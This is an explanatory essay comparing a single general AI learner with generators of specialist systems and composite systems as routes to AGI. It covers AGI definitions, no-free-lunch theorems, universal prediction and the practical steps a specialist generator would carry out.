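# One general learner or many specialised systems as a route to artificial general intelligence

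## The question, the terms and the positions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for artificial intelligence that can handle a wide range of tasks, usually about as wide a range as a capable person can. Most past AI systems did one job each, such as playing chess or translating text. People who expect AGI disagree about the shape it will take. One possibility is a single system that learns to do everything. Another is a single system that builds a specialist whenever somebody brings it a new field. A third is that nobody ever builds a general system, and the breadth comes from many separate specialists plus some way of sending each job to the right one. The choice between one system and many would matter much less if a general learner could generate specialists.

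Nearly all the systems in this debate are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The adjustable numbers in those steps are called weights, and training sets them. A training program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. When training stops, developers usually freeze the weights and ship them as a fixed file.

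Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a narrower set of data or tasks. Developers can achieve a similar end with less computation by training an adapter, a small set of added weights, while leaving the original weights unchanged. In distillation, they train one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another, so that the small model acquires some of the large one's behaviour but needs much less computation to run.

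A learner's inductive bias is the set of assumptions that makes it prefer some explanations of its data over others. Every learner needs such assumptions, because no finite set of examples settles what it should conclude about the next case. Engineers can, for instance, build an image network to respond to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears in the picture. This built-in assumption helps with photographs but would be a poor one for a spreadsheet, where a number's meaning depends largely on its column.

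### Four designs

Suppose a hospital wants software that examines a chest X-ray and lists any signs of pneumonia, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart for a radiologist to check. The hospital could get this software in at least four ways, which people often conflate when arguing about AGI.

The hospital's engineers could use a general learning algorithm, meaning a training procedure that people can run afresh in many domains without redesigning it. They run it on X-rays that radiologists have labelled and get a network that only reads chest X-rays. Another team runs the same procedure on satellite photographs. The algorithm is general, but each resulting network is a specialised system, meaning one built or tuned for a single domain and judged only there. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, describe much the same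 combination in protein folding. They expect that as computing power grows, builders will need less and less knowledge of proteins, but the resulting system will still benefit from specialising in them.

A general model is one trained system that performs tasks in many domains. Nobody has to build a separate system for the hospital, because the radiologist can give the film to the same model that drafts her letters and ask what the film shows.

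A generator takes a description of a domain and produces a specialised system for it. For example, a hospital that wants a system to read X-rays might write a page specifying that the patients are adults, the images come from two makes of X-ray machine, urgent cases must be flagged within a minute, and no data may leave the building. The generator then has to find or request suitable images, choose a starting model and a training method, train the system, test it on patients whose X-rays were not used in training, and deliver it. After that, the hospital could switch the generator off. The generator may or may not be able to read X-rays itself.

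Finally, the hospital could buy separate products from several firms to find fractures, measure the heart and spot fluid around the lungs, then install a coordinator that sends each film to the right products and merges their findings. This is a composite system. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025), a position paper that favours such systems, compares trying to make one model good at everything to forcing a family doctor to perform brain surgery.

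In a rough notation:

- General learning algorithm: specialist = A(labelled data), with the same A in every domain.
- General model: answer = M(input), with the same M in every domain.
- Generator: specialist = G(description), with the same G in every domain.
- Composite system: answer = C(S1(input), S2(input), ...), where C is the coordinator and separate teams built S1, S2 and the rest.

People confuse A and G because both return a specialist. Somebody must supply A with labelled data, but G needs only a description. Much of a machine-learning engineer's work is getting from a description to labelled data, which includes finding the data, cleaning it, deciding what counts as an error, and noticing that the test was too easy. A generator has to do this work, which a general learning algorithm leaves to people.

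Real systems mix the designs. A firm that fine-tunes the same general model twice, once to read X-rays and once to read skin photographs, has two specialised systems with a common core. A common core is whatever a family of derived systems shares, which may be a learning algorithm, trained weights, or both. Some large models contain many sub-networks and route each input to a few of them. Goldfeder and colleagues count such models as a concession to specialisation, since the breadth comes from specialised parts. These models are still general in the sense above, because the parts form one trained system and were not built separately for separate domains. The generator is named for what it produces, so it could be a general model that writes and runs training code, or a team of narrower systems that each handle one stage of the work.

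When one system learns several tasks, learning one may improve its performance on another, which is called transfer, or worsen it, which is called interference or negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues connect transfer with tasks that share an underlying structure, and interference with tasks that compete for the network's capacity or require conflicting changes to its weights. Only experiments can determine how often each happens, and at what model size.

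### Doing tasks and learning them

Which of the four designs would count as AGI depends on what intelligence means, and the word is ambiguous. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler points out that people call a child intelligent because of her capacity to learn and an expert intelligent because of his competence. In humans the two go together, so the ambiguity rarely matters. But a scientist who took a drug that blocked the formation of long-term memories could still solve hard problems in his field, and nobody would deny his intelligence, although he would never learn anything lasting again.

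AI developers routinely separate the capacity to learn from competence at a task. Each released version of a system can be fixed software that performs without learning. Drexler adds that AI systems can acquire knowledge by download, whereas people need instruction and study, and that developers can pool the experience of many running copies to train an improved version centrally. For example, a thousand hospitals could run the same fixed X-ray reader and send their difficult cases to the developer, which would use them to train a better reader for all the hospitals.

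Drexler therefore defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. On his account, developing a capability means implementing a system that has it, and the system that does the implementing need not change, so his definition is close to that of a generator.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the same distinction to sort definitions of AGI. One axis separates AI that can learn to do tasks from AI that can do them out of the box. The other is scope: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. The definitions they examine include those of Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, François Chollet, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to do useful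 tasks that humans can't. The table sorts these definitions by their wording.

| Whose definition | What the system must have | Doing or learning | Objection from Goldfeder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Doing | Finite resources cannot deliver strong ability across all computable environments |
| Chollet | Efficiency in acquiring new skills | Learning | Chollet himself grants that human cognition is general only in a limited sense |
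| Hendrycks and colleagues | The cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Doing | Human cognition is not general, and the target is too narrow |
| Hassabis | Ability to do nearly any cognitive task that humans can do | Doing | Leaves out physical tasks such as locomotion |
| OpenAI | Autonomy, and better performance than humans at most economically valuable work | Doing | Testing it would take an ever-growing set of benchmarks |
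| Goldfeder and colleagues | Ability to adapt quickly to any useful task | Learning | (their own proposal) |

Their objections rest on three tests: a definition should be feasible, consistent with its own use of the word "general", and measurable. They think the learning definitions are clearly easier to measure, because one can time how fast a system picks up a new skill. This advantage looks smaller than they suggest, because somebody still has to choose the skills, and they leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. A laboratory that wanted to compute the score would therefore run into a version of the problem they find in OpenAI's definition.

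If AGI means doing, a general model that already reads X-rays, drafts contracts and repairs code is a candidate, and so is a composite system with enough members, but a generator that has built nothing yet is not. If AGI means learning, the generator becomes the strongest candidate, even if it cannot read an X-ray. A composite of frozen specialists fails however many members it has, because it cannot add a specialist to detect a disease that appeared last month. A general learning algorithm passes in part, since it learns whatever people prepare for it. A general model with frozen weights is harder to classify. Language models can often take up an unfamiliar task from instructions and examples in their input without any change to their weights, but anyone who reserves the word "learning" for lasting change will not count that.

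The Decoder reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, thinks he would probably have called today's models AGI seven years ago, but also thinks they still lack the ability to learn from experience.

The term AGI is ambiguous in two other ways. One is the level of ability it implies. OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was imminent with its model Astra, and Musser responded in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* by asking what the term now means. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told him that many people use AGI to mean superhuman ability, although generality and level of ability are independent. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, for example, and the first large language models were general but barely articulate. On that view, AGI arrived some years ago. The other ambiguity is whether the term depends on how a system learns.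 Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, does not call today's systems AGI because they need to take in most of the internet to learn what they know, an objection that has little to do with what they can do.

The word "general" is also ambiguous, and this led to a public quarrel in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and one of Goldfeder's co-authors, said that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that humans, who are poor at chess compared with machines, only seem general to themselves. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence. Hassabis claimed that a general architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and today's large AI models both approximate a Turing machine, an idealised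 mathematical model of a computer. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even if brains have this theoretical ability, limits on time, memory and attention mean they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The two sides sound further apart than they are. Hassabis concedes that any finite system has to specialise to some degree around what it is learning. The remaining dispute is largely over whether "general" should describe what an architecture could learn with unlimited resources or what it can learn with real ones, and settling it would not show which of the four designs would work best.

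### Who holds what

The case for one general system rests partly on Hassabis's claim about architectures, though in January 2026 he paired it with the judgement that existing systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, whom the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), made the bolder forecast that a single unified agent would outperform a collection of services at most tasks once somebody can build one.

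LeCun and his co-authors favour specialisation because they expect a system that devotes limited resources to a few tasks to outperform one that spreads them over many. They want the field to aim for fast adaptation, build the strongest specialised systems it can, and combine them when a task needs more than one.

In Drexler's view, a pool of AI services can collectively provide general intelligence if it includes a service that develops new ones, so no single agent needs to have general intelligence itself. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), he describes even the generalist as filling a specialised role, with some models directing others.

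Hanson thinks that intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argues that most of the value in tools lies in the more specific ones, and that progress in AI, like most innovation, will probably come through many small improvements. He had long defended this view against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

These positions do not correspond exactly to the four designs. Hassabis's claim is about what an architecture can learn, so it is compatible with running that architecture separately in every domain. LeCun's side wants specialists but measures intelligence by how fast a system learns new tasks, which requires a fairly general learner. Drexler's pool of services is in effect a generator made of many parts. The sharpest disagreement is probably between Shah and Hanson, over whether one integrated system would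 outperform a large stock of separate tools.

### What could settle it

Seven kinds of evidence bear on the dispute, and they differ in what they could establish even if the work were flawless. Mathematical theory can permanently rule out a design if the world meets the theorem's assumptions. LeCun's side and Hassabis both accept the "no free lunch" argument, that no single learning method is best for every problem, as a limit on finite systems. How much this limit matters depends on whether the problems people care about resemble the ones in the theorem. Arguments about cost can show which design a sensible buyer would choose at given prices. This is weaker than showing what is possible, and the answer may change with prices.

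The historical record, from the problem-solving programs of the late 1950s to present language models, can show which parts of a supposedly general core builders reused and which they had to rebuild for each domain. But nobody can rerun those decades with another design, so it is hard to separate the effect of better ideas from that of faster computers. Brains and human experts can prove that a certain combination of breadth and skill is possible. The same route may not be convenient for engineers, though, because brains, unlike software, cannot copy their skills to one another.

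Controlled experiments isolate causes best. If a researcher trains a generalist and a specialist on the same data with the same computing budget, any consistent gap between them comes from the design, at least for models of that size on those tasks. Trials in which AI systems build other AI systems come closest to the question of the generator, since they can measure whether a system given a description delivers a working specialist. How much such a trial shows depends on how much of the job the organisers did in advance by choosing the task, supplying the data and writing the scoring program. Deployed systems show what people will pay for under present prices, laws and habits. A design may be missing from the market because it works badly or because nobody has managed to build it yet, and sales figures alone cannot show which.

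## What mathematical theory says about general learners

Mathematicians have proved two kinds of result about general learners. The "no free lunch" theorems of the 1990s imply that no learner beats random guessing when its results are averaged over every conceivable problem. A line of work that Ray Solomonoff began in the 1960s describes a single predictor that would eventually learn to predict any pattern a computer program can generate. These results are compatible, though they appear to conflict, because they weight the possible problems differently. Much of the argument about AGI depends on which weighting better matches the real world.

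### The no-free-lunch theorems

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the version of the no-free-lunch theorem for learning from labelled examples. Loosely speaking, given any two learning algorithms, each makes fewer errors than the other on the same number of possible problems. He counted errors only on cases outside the training data, since a learner can do well on the training cases by memorising them.

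Suppose a domain has three possible inputs, each labelled 0 (no) or 1 (yes). There are eight possible labelling rules, from 000 to 111. A learner sees the labels of the first two inputs and has to guess the third. If it sees 0 and 0, the true rule is either 000 or 001, so either guess is right under one rule and wrong under the other. The same is true for any other pair of labels. If all eight rules are equally likely, every learner therefore averages 50% on the third input. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the first two labels carry no information about the third.

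The spread of results can also be the same for every strategy. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) imagine somebody who guesses each morning, for three days, whether the oatmeal will be tasty, based only on the previous days. There are 128 possible strategies and eight possible histories. Every strategy, sensible or not, makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one.

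Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar theorem for search, where an algorithm tries one point after another in the hope of finding, say, the lowest cost. In symbols, for any two algorithms a and b,

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where the sum runs over every possible cost function f, m is the number of distinct points tried, and d is the series of costs found. It follows that a method that always moves downhill is no better at finding low points, averaged over all cost functions, than one that always moves uphill.

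All these averages treat every problem as equally likely. Suppose instead that, in the three-input example, the constant rules 000 and 111 have probability 1/4 each and the other six rules have 1/12 each. After seeing 0 and 0, the learner knows that the rule is either 000 or 001. The probability that the third label is 0 is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4, so the learner should guess 0. After two different labels, 0 and 1 are still equally likely. Overall, a learner that repeats the label when the first two match guesses the third correctly 2/3 of the time on average, while one that guesses the opposite label in those cases is correct 1/3 of the time.

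Uneven weights don't always favour the sensible-looking learner, though. If 001 and 110 have probability 1/4 each and the other six rules have 1/12 each, then after 0 and 0 the best guess is 1. Wolpert (2020) stresses in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that evidence of real problems not being equally likely does not by itself establish which algorithm to use. An algorithm's expected score is the sum, over all problems, of each problem's probability times the algorithm's score on it, so to do well it must score highly on the problems that are likely in the real world. Wolpert also denies that the theorems recommend equal weights, which he uses as a tool for proving results about other cases.

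Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, explain that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is "closed under permutation". This means that shuffling the values of any function in the set among its inputs always gives a function that is also in the set. For example, if a prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, every order of opening them takes two tries on average. If it is equally likely to be behind the first or second door but never behind the third, opening the third door last takes 1.5 tries on average, and opening it first takes 2.5.

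Few sets of labelling rules are closed under permutation. The eight rules above can form 255 non-empty sets, of which 15 are closed. With four inputs, the count is 31 out of 65,535. Igel and Toussaint report that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed under permutation. For functions on the real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) similarly concludes that no-free-lunch results hold only in a few extreme cases.

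The theorems also assume that a learner has only data to work with. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms take a second input, a model, which here means the set of candidate explanations the user considers plausible. Learning theory often shows that such an algorithm does as well as possible given its model. Similarly, a hospital's description could rule out many explanations before the generator receives any X-rays, for example by stating that the make of machine has nothing to do with the disease. But somebody still has to know which explanations the description rules out, or the generator has to have learned this elsewhere. Descriptions would be no help if they bore no relation to the problems they came with.

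### How much structure real problems share

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems are very unlike a uniform sample of all problems. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. A very short program can output a million alternating 0s and 1s, but there is almost certainly no such program for the results of a million coin flips, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences of flips. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all strings can be shortened by k bits or more, so fewer than one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more.

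A uniform sample of problems therefore consists almost entirely of noise. Goldblum and colleagues prove that on randomly labelled data, no classifier of bounded size can do appreciably better than chance once there are enough cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald similarly argue, from a philosophical perspective, that assuming a uniform distribution amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

Goldblum and colleagues then checked whether real labels are compressible. A trained network gives each possible label a probability, and a standard coding method can use those probabilities to compress the true labels into a file, which is small if the network is usually confident and right. The researchers added the size of the compressed network and the decompression code, so that storing the answers in the network's weights wouldn't count as compression. The total was still well below the size of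 the plain list of labels for most of the spreadsheet-like datasets they tried, and the method also compressed the labels of two standard image collections.

One experiment applied networks designed for photographs to tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays. Each row was turned into a small image with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels had no special connection, so the assumptions built into the networks were wrong for the data, but the networks still learned to predict the labels. A mathematical bound on their error, based on how compressible the trained networks were, came close to the measured error. This suggests that a general preference for simple rules explained most of their success. The experiment is good evidence that a network can learn from data it wasn't designed for, but a network designed for tables might have done better still, so it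 is little evidence that a mismatched learner can compete with a specialised one.

Language models showed the same bias towards simplicity. The team generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that OpenAI's GPT-3 models assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights produced simple repetitive sequences much more often than would be expected by chance, so some of the bias comes from the architecture.

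Researchers tend to publish datasets in which somebody has found something to predict, rather than random data such as lottery draws, so there is a selection effect here. This probably matters less for AGI than for philosophy, since the problems people want solved are selected in a similar way. Wolpert replies to arguments of this type that anyone who favours short programs has assumed a particular distribution of problems, which is consistent with his theorems. That seems right, but the practical conclusion of Goldblum and colleagues still holds, because they offer evidence that the assumption fits. They go too far when they say that the theorems should play no part in discussions of inductive bias, because the theorems are still the clearest demonstration that every learner needs one.

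A generator would also have to choose a method for each new domain. Engineers usually do this by cross-validation, training several candidates on part of the data and keeping the one that does best on the rest. A bad candidate can win by luck, but this risk grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that even with 100 million candidates and 20,000 held-out cases, the winner's error on new cases will, with over 99% probability, exceed its held-out error by less than 3.4 percentage points. (Their formula actually gives about 2.4 points.)

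Wolpert's theorems imply, however, that choosing the *worst* candidate works just as well on average over all problems. The two results are compatible because, if problems really were uniformly random, nearly every candidate would score about 50% on the held-out cases, and the choice would make little difference. On real problems, candidates' scores often differ far more. The guarantee also requires new cases to come from the same source as the held-out ones, so it would no longer hold if the hospital bought a different scanner. Nor does it account for the resources needed to train 100 million candidates, a procedure that Goldblum and colleagues themselves call impractical.

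They also give an example of a single learner for both small and large datasets. GoogLeNet, a small image network, does well on small datasets, and ViT, a larger one, does well on large datasets. The team trained both and blended their outputs, with a penalty for relying on ViT. The blend matched the better network at each dataset size. They present this as one general learner, but it is also close to a composite system of two separately trained networks and a rule for combining them, and the mathematics doesn't distinguish between the two descriptions.

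### Universal prediction, and its price

Solomonoff's predictor considers every program whose output matches the data so far. It gives a program of l bits the weight 2^(−l), so a 10-bit program counts for 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. This weighting is called the universal prior. The predictor then gives each possible next symbol a probability proportional to the total weight of the programs that output it next.

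The guarantee on its errors has a short proof when the data contain no randomness. Suppose a program of K bits generates the data. The weights of all programs add up to at most 1, and the true program always keeps its weight of 2^(−K) because it never contradicts the data. Each time the vote is wrong, the predictor discards at least half of the remaining weight. This can happen at most K times, because another mistake would leave less weight than the true program holds. So if a 1,000-bit program generates the data, the predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes in an endless sequence. When the data are partly random, the expected squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over all time, total at most (ln 2 / 2) × K, or about 0.35K.

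This learning algorithm is fully general, since nobody has to redesign it for medicine, chess or weather. But nobody can run it, because some programs compute forever without producing their next symbol, and no procedure can identify all of them in advance. The choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data, but the constant can be large. A language with built-in commands for drawing lungs would make chest X-rays much easier to predict early on, so a designer could bring in specialised knowledge through the language.

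Marcus Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action around 2000, with a theoretical agent called AIXI. AIXI considers every program that could be its environment, receiving its actions and returning observations and rewards. It weights these programs in Solomonoff's way and discards those that conflict with its experience. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will choose equally well later. AIXI is incomputable too, and the limit on prediction mistakes does not carry over to rewards. If an agent must choose between two doors, one of which leads to an empty room and locks permanently behind it, and nothing it has seen indicates which, it cannot guarantee a good outcome because it cannot undo the wrong choice.

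In 1973, Leonid Levin had found a version that a computer can run, for problems where one can check a proposed answer. Levin search runs all programs side by side and gives each program of l bits a share 2^(−l) of the computing time. If a program of l bits finds and checks an answer in time t, the search takes about 2^l × t. For a program that runs in a millionth of a second, the search takes about one second if the program is 20 bits long and about 36 years if it is 50 bits long. If the program takes one second, the search takes about 12 days at 20 bits and 36 million years at 50 bits.

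The factor 2^l doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so theorists call the method optimal up to a constant. In practice, the constant is too large for the method to be usable. Fifty bits is only about six characters of text. Goldblum and colleagues mention a nearly state-of-the-art image model whose code fits into 280 characters, using an existing software library. At eight bits per character, that is 2,240 bits, which makes the factor 2^2,240, a number with 675 digits.

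A practical generator must therefore be much better at selecting which programs to try first. If a system trained on existing code had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a useful program on each attempt, it would need about a thousand attempts on average, however long the program was. Its generality would then depend on how well its training covered the new domain. A universal search procedure can in theory work with almost no knowledge, but any version fast enough to use would need a lot.

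### Can the core be simple?

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves a result that limits some people's hope that a general learner will have a small core, a page or two of elegant mathematics that works everywhere. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, asked whether a computable predictor could be both simple and nearly universal. He generously assumed that the predictor has unlimited time, storage and data, and that it has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

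For any predictor p, his proof constructs a sequence that p gets wrong at every step. The first symbol is the opposite of what p predicts before seeing any data, and each later symbol is the opposite of what p predicts after seeing the symbols so far. The sequence is computable, and the program that generates it is only slightly longer than p, since it consists of p plus an instruction to flip each prediction. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is about as simple as the predictor. So a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least about n.

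Legg also showed that a predictor of about that size exists. It runs all programs of up to n bits and follows the first one that agrees with the data. It needs a built-in count of how many of these programs produce output forever, which determines how long it waits for them. No algorithm can compute this count for every n, so the proof doesn't provide a general way to build the predictor.

This is a weaker objection to a simple core than it sounds, because the sequences it depends on are very strange. Legg proved that one simple predictor learns every sequence for which some program produces the nth symbol in fewer than 2^n steps, at least from some point on. Nearly anything an engineer would want to predict probably falls well within that limit. But the predictor is extremely slow. To predict the symbol after the nth, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, which comes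 to about 5 × 10^30 steps after only 50 symbols. And if a predictor's running time counts as part of its complexity, a similar impossibility result holds.

The theorem also applies to the finished predictor, which can be more complex than the procedure that made it. A short training program that reads a large library can produce a network with billions of weights, which may be complex enough to predict a great deal because of what the library contained. So Legg's result counts against a simple general model but is compatible with a simple general learning algorithm. If specialised systems share a core that is fast and useful across many domains, most of that core's content probably has to come from data or a long design process.

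### The theoretical case against AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorem to reject any definition of AGI that covers everything computable. They then restate in terms of energy their case for concentrating limited resources, arguing that if an approach spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, each task's share tends to zero.

Wolpert and Macready's theorems are separate from the energy argument. The two counted only the distinct points an algorithm tries and explicitly left out running time, so their results would hold even for a machine with unlimited energy. The energy argument doesn't require all problems to be equally likely, but it does require the tasks to have little in common. Suppose ten tasks each take 100 units of training, and 90 of those units are spent learning something all ten share. Training ten separate systems takes 1,000 units, while training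 the shared part once and adding 10 units for each task takes 190. If the tasks share nothing or interfere with one another, the advantage of sharing disappears or reverses.

The theorems also don't favour many specialists over one general system. In Wolpert's framework, a learner is any rule that turns data into predictions. A collection of specialists with a coordinator is such a rule, so it also averages 50% in the world of eight equally likely labelling rules. A specialist does better because its assumptions fit its domain. Under the theorem, a general system that recognised the domain and made the same assumptions would do equally well. Goldfeder and colleagues largely accept this, saying that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry won't match a protein specialist such as AlphaFold unless it specialises internally.

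They are right that no feasible system could learn everything computable, but Legg's proof supports this better than the no-free-lunch theorem does, because it doesn't depend on how likely the problems are. This limit matters less for definitions of AGI than they suggest. Even Legg and Hutter's definition, which covers all computable environments, gives an environment of complexity K the weight 2^(−K), so simple environments dominate the score. An agent could therefore score well while failing in almost every environment.

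Goldfeder and colleagues also make a theoretical argument about planning. They cite proofs that planning is intractable in the worst case, even in a basic formalism where the world is a list of true-or-false facts and each action changes some of them. With 50 such facts there are about 10^15 possible states. They infer that there is no reason to expect broad generality to take little computation, and that an agent restricted to a narrow range of environments and goals can exploit their structure and avoid the worst cases.

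This is a good argument against expecting any planner to be quick on every possible problem. It is a weaker argument for specialists, because the hard cases are hard for specialised systems too. A delivery firm's specialised planner would also be slow if the firm's problems included worst-case ones. If they don't, a general system could spot the structure that makes them easier and use the same shortcut as the specialised planner. Worst-case theory doesn't establish whether spotting that structure would take a trivial amount of computing time or most of the total.

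| Claim | What supports it | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| No learner beats the others averaged over all problems | No-free-lunch theorems | All problems equally likely |
| No computable predictor learns every computable sequence | Legg's proof | Nothing; it holds with unlimited time and data |
| No planner is quick on every planning problem | Complexity theory | Standard unproved conjectures about computation |
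| Covering more tasks lowers performance on each | Finite resources | Little useful overlap between the tasks |
| Specialists beat one general system on the tasks people care about | None of the theorems | Measurements on those tasks |

LeCun and Hassabis mixed several of these claims when they argued in December 2025. LeCun said people are weak at chess because they lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves, which is a point about finite resources. Hassabis replied, as The Decoder reports, that it was amazing people could invent chess at all, let alone science and the 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

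Hassabis usefully distinguishes general intelligence from universal intelligence, the ability to act well in all computable environments, but his appeal to Turing machines proves less than it seems to. A Turing machine can run any program, but to learn it has to find the right one. An ordinary laptop with enough memory is also approximately a Turing machine, and it learns nothing until somebody installs a program that learns. The claim that a system could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data conflicts with Legg's proof if it is taken literally, as a claim about one fixed learner. It is more defensible as a claim about an architecture that can grow. For every level of complexity, some large enough predictor can handle it, but no single predictor can handle every level, and the existence of a suitable predictor doesn't guarantee that training would find it.

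Goldblum and colleagues add that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do a bounded amount of computation on each input and can hold only a finite amount of text, so they fall short of a Turing machine even when they write out their intermediate steps. External memory would relax the limit on text, but every physical computer is finite. Hassabis allows for this with the word "approximate".

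LeCun's side also has a weak argument, its reply that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. Nearly all of those functions are noise that no learner could predict, so failing on them doesn't matter. Whether a system is general enough to be useful depends on how well it handles the rest, which have structure, and counting all possible functions doesn't measure how well a brain or a machine does that.

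### What theory cannot settle

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces a given set of data, suggests a precise way to test whether a common core is worthwhile. The test adds up the lengths of the shortest programs for medicine, law and each other domain, then compares the total with the length of the shortest single program that reproduces all the data. If the single program is much shorter than the total, the domains share structure that a common core could learn once. If the two lengths are nearly equal, a common core would offer little beyond convenience.

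Nobody can compute either length, because no algorithm can find the shortest program in general. Researchers can find only upper limits, by building compressors, and in practice training a model is a good way to build one. If they find no common structure, there may be none, or the model may have been too small or the training method may have been poor. Even a large overlap would not show how quickly a learner could find it, or whether training on one domain would damage what the system had learned about another.

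Legg showed another limit on proof. In any consistent formal system rich enough to state the claim, nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns all sequences up to a given complexity once that complexity passes a certain threshold, even if the predictor does learn them. He put the threshold at around 1,000 bits, roughly the length of a long sentence, and concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Choosing between one general learner and many specialists will probably also depend mainly on experiment, since the theorems don't include prices, deadlines or a particular list of tasks.

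## What each route requires and what it costs

Every step between a customer's request and a working product costs money. A generator would automate most of these steps, whereas the builders of a composite system have to repeat them for each specialist. Which route is cheaper depends largely on how much of the work for one domain carries over to the next.

### The work of a generator

Two proposals from 2019 cover most of what a generator of specialist systems would have to do. Drexler treats AI development as ordinary engineering. Developers choose and define a task, then design, train, test and deploy a system, collect feedback from its use and upgrade it, and these stages overlap and repeat. Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) proposes a more ambitious "AI-generating algorithm" that would learn to produce general AI with as little human design as possible. It would have to find network architectures,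 find learning algorithms, and create environments to learn in. Clune wanted to produce one general intelligence, but a generator of specialists would face the same three problems on a smaller scale. Including the customer's limits on money and hardware, the generator would have about eight jobs to do.

Suppose a grower with several large tomato greenhouses asks for software that will lower the gas bill without harming the crop by controlling the heating, vents and watering.

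The generator first has to turn this request into a task with a score. If the score were only the gas bill, the best controller would turn the boilers off. Adding the value of the tomatoes helps only if the score covers a whole season, because cold nights in February may reduce the harvest in April. Drexler expects objectives to come with limits on scope of action, purpose, resources and side effects. Here the generator might specify that the controller can't operate the pesticide sprayers and must keep the humidity below the level at which mould spreads. In his sketch of an automated design system, one layer talks with the customer and another turns the informal description into a technical specification, which the customer can refine. He also suggests that a model of what people generally approve of could fill in much of what the customer leaves unsaid.

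The next step is to obtain data or build a practice environment. The grower may have ten years of sensor records, but they cover only the settings people chose. If nobody let the temperature fall below 15°C at night, the records can't show what happens at 12°C. The generator therefore needs a simulator or permission to experiment in a real greenhouse.

Clune thought that creating environments was the least studied of his three problems and probably the hardest. A learner needs suitable tasks in a suitable order, and the order depends on what it can already do. Selecting learners by their score on the target task doesn't help if nearly every early attempt gets the same score. Nobody could breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by selecting those with the best IQ test results, for example. Selecting by score can also lead the search in the wrong direction. Clune points out that rewarding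 engineers for heating food a little faster would not have led to the microwave oven, which came out of radar research. He concluded that creating environments with a particular task in mind works best when the learner is already fairly close to the desired skill. This is encouraging for a system that generates specialists, because many customers want something only slightly better than what they have.

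The environment also limits what a system can learn. Programs have become very strong at Go by playing against themselves, but Clune notes that no amount of Go would teach them to drive. Similarly, a simulated greenhouse without insects can't prepare a controller for a whitefly outbreak.

The generator then chooses a starting model and a training method. It could start from random weights, a controller for another crop, or a large general model. Clune describes two ways of learning how to learn. One searches for starting weights that let a network learn any task in a family with a few ordinary training steps. The other trains a network that then adapts to each new task through changes in its internal activity, while its weights stay fixed. A generator that had already built controllers for tomatoes, peppers and cucumbers could use the first method to find starting weights that adapt quickly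 to aubergines.

The generator also has to search with limited computing time. Training 64 candidate designs for 64 hours each takes 4,096 machine-hours. The generator could instead train all 64 for one hour, the best 32 from scratch for two hours, the best 16 for four, and so on, until it trains a single design for 64 hours. This takes only 448 machine-hours, but the generator would probably discard a design that learned slowly at first, even if it would eventually have been the best. Learning to learn requires especially heavy computation because it involves training on many tasks, and Clune lists computing power among the main obstacles.

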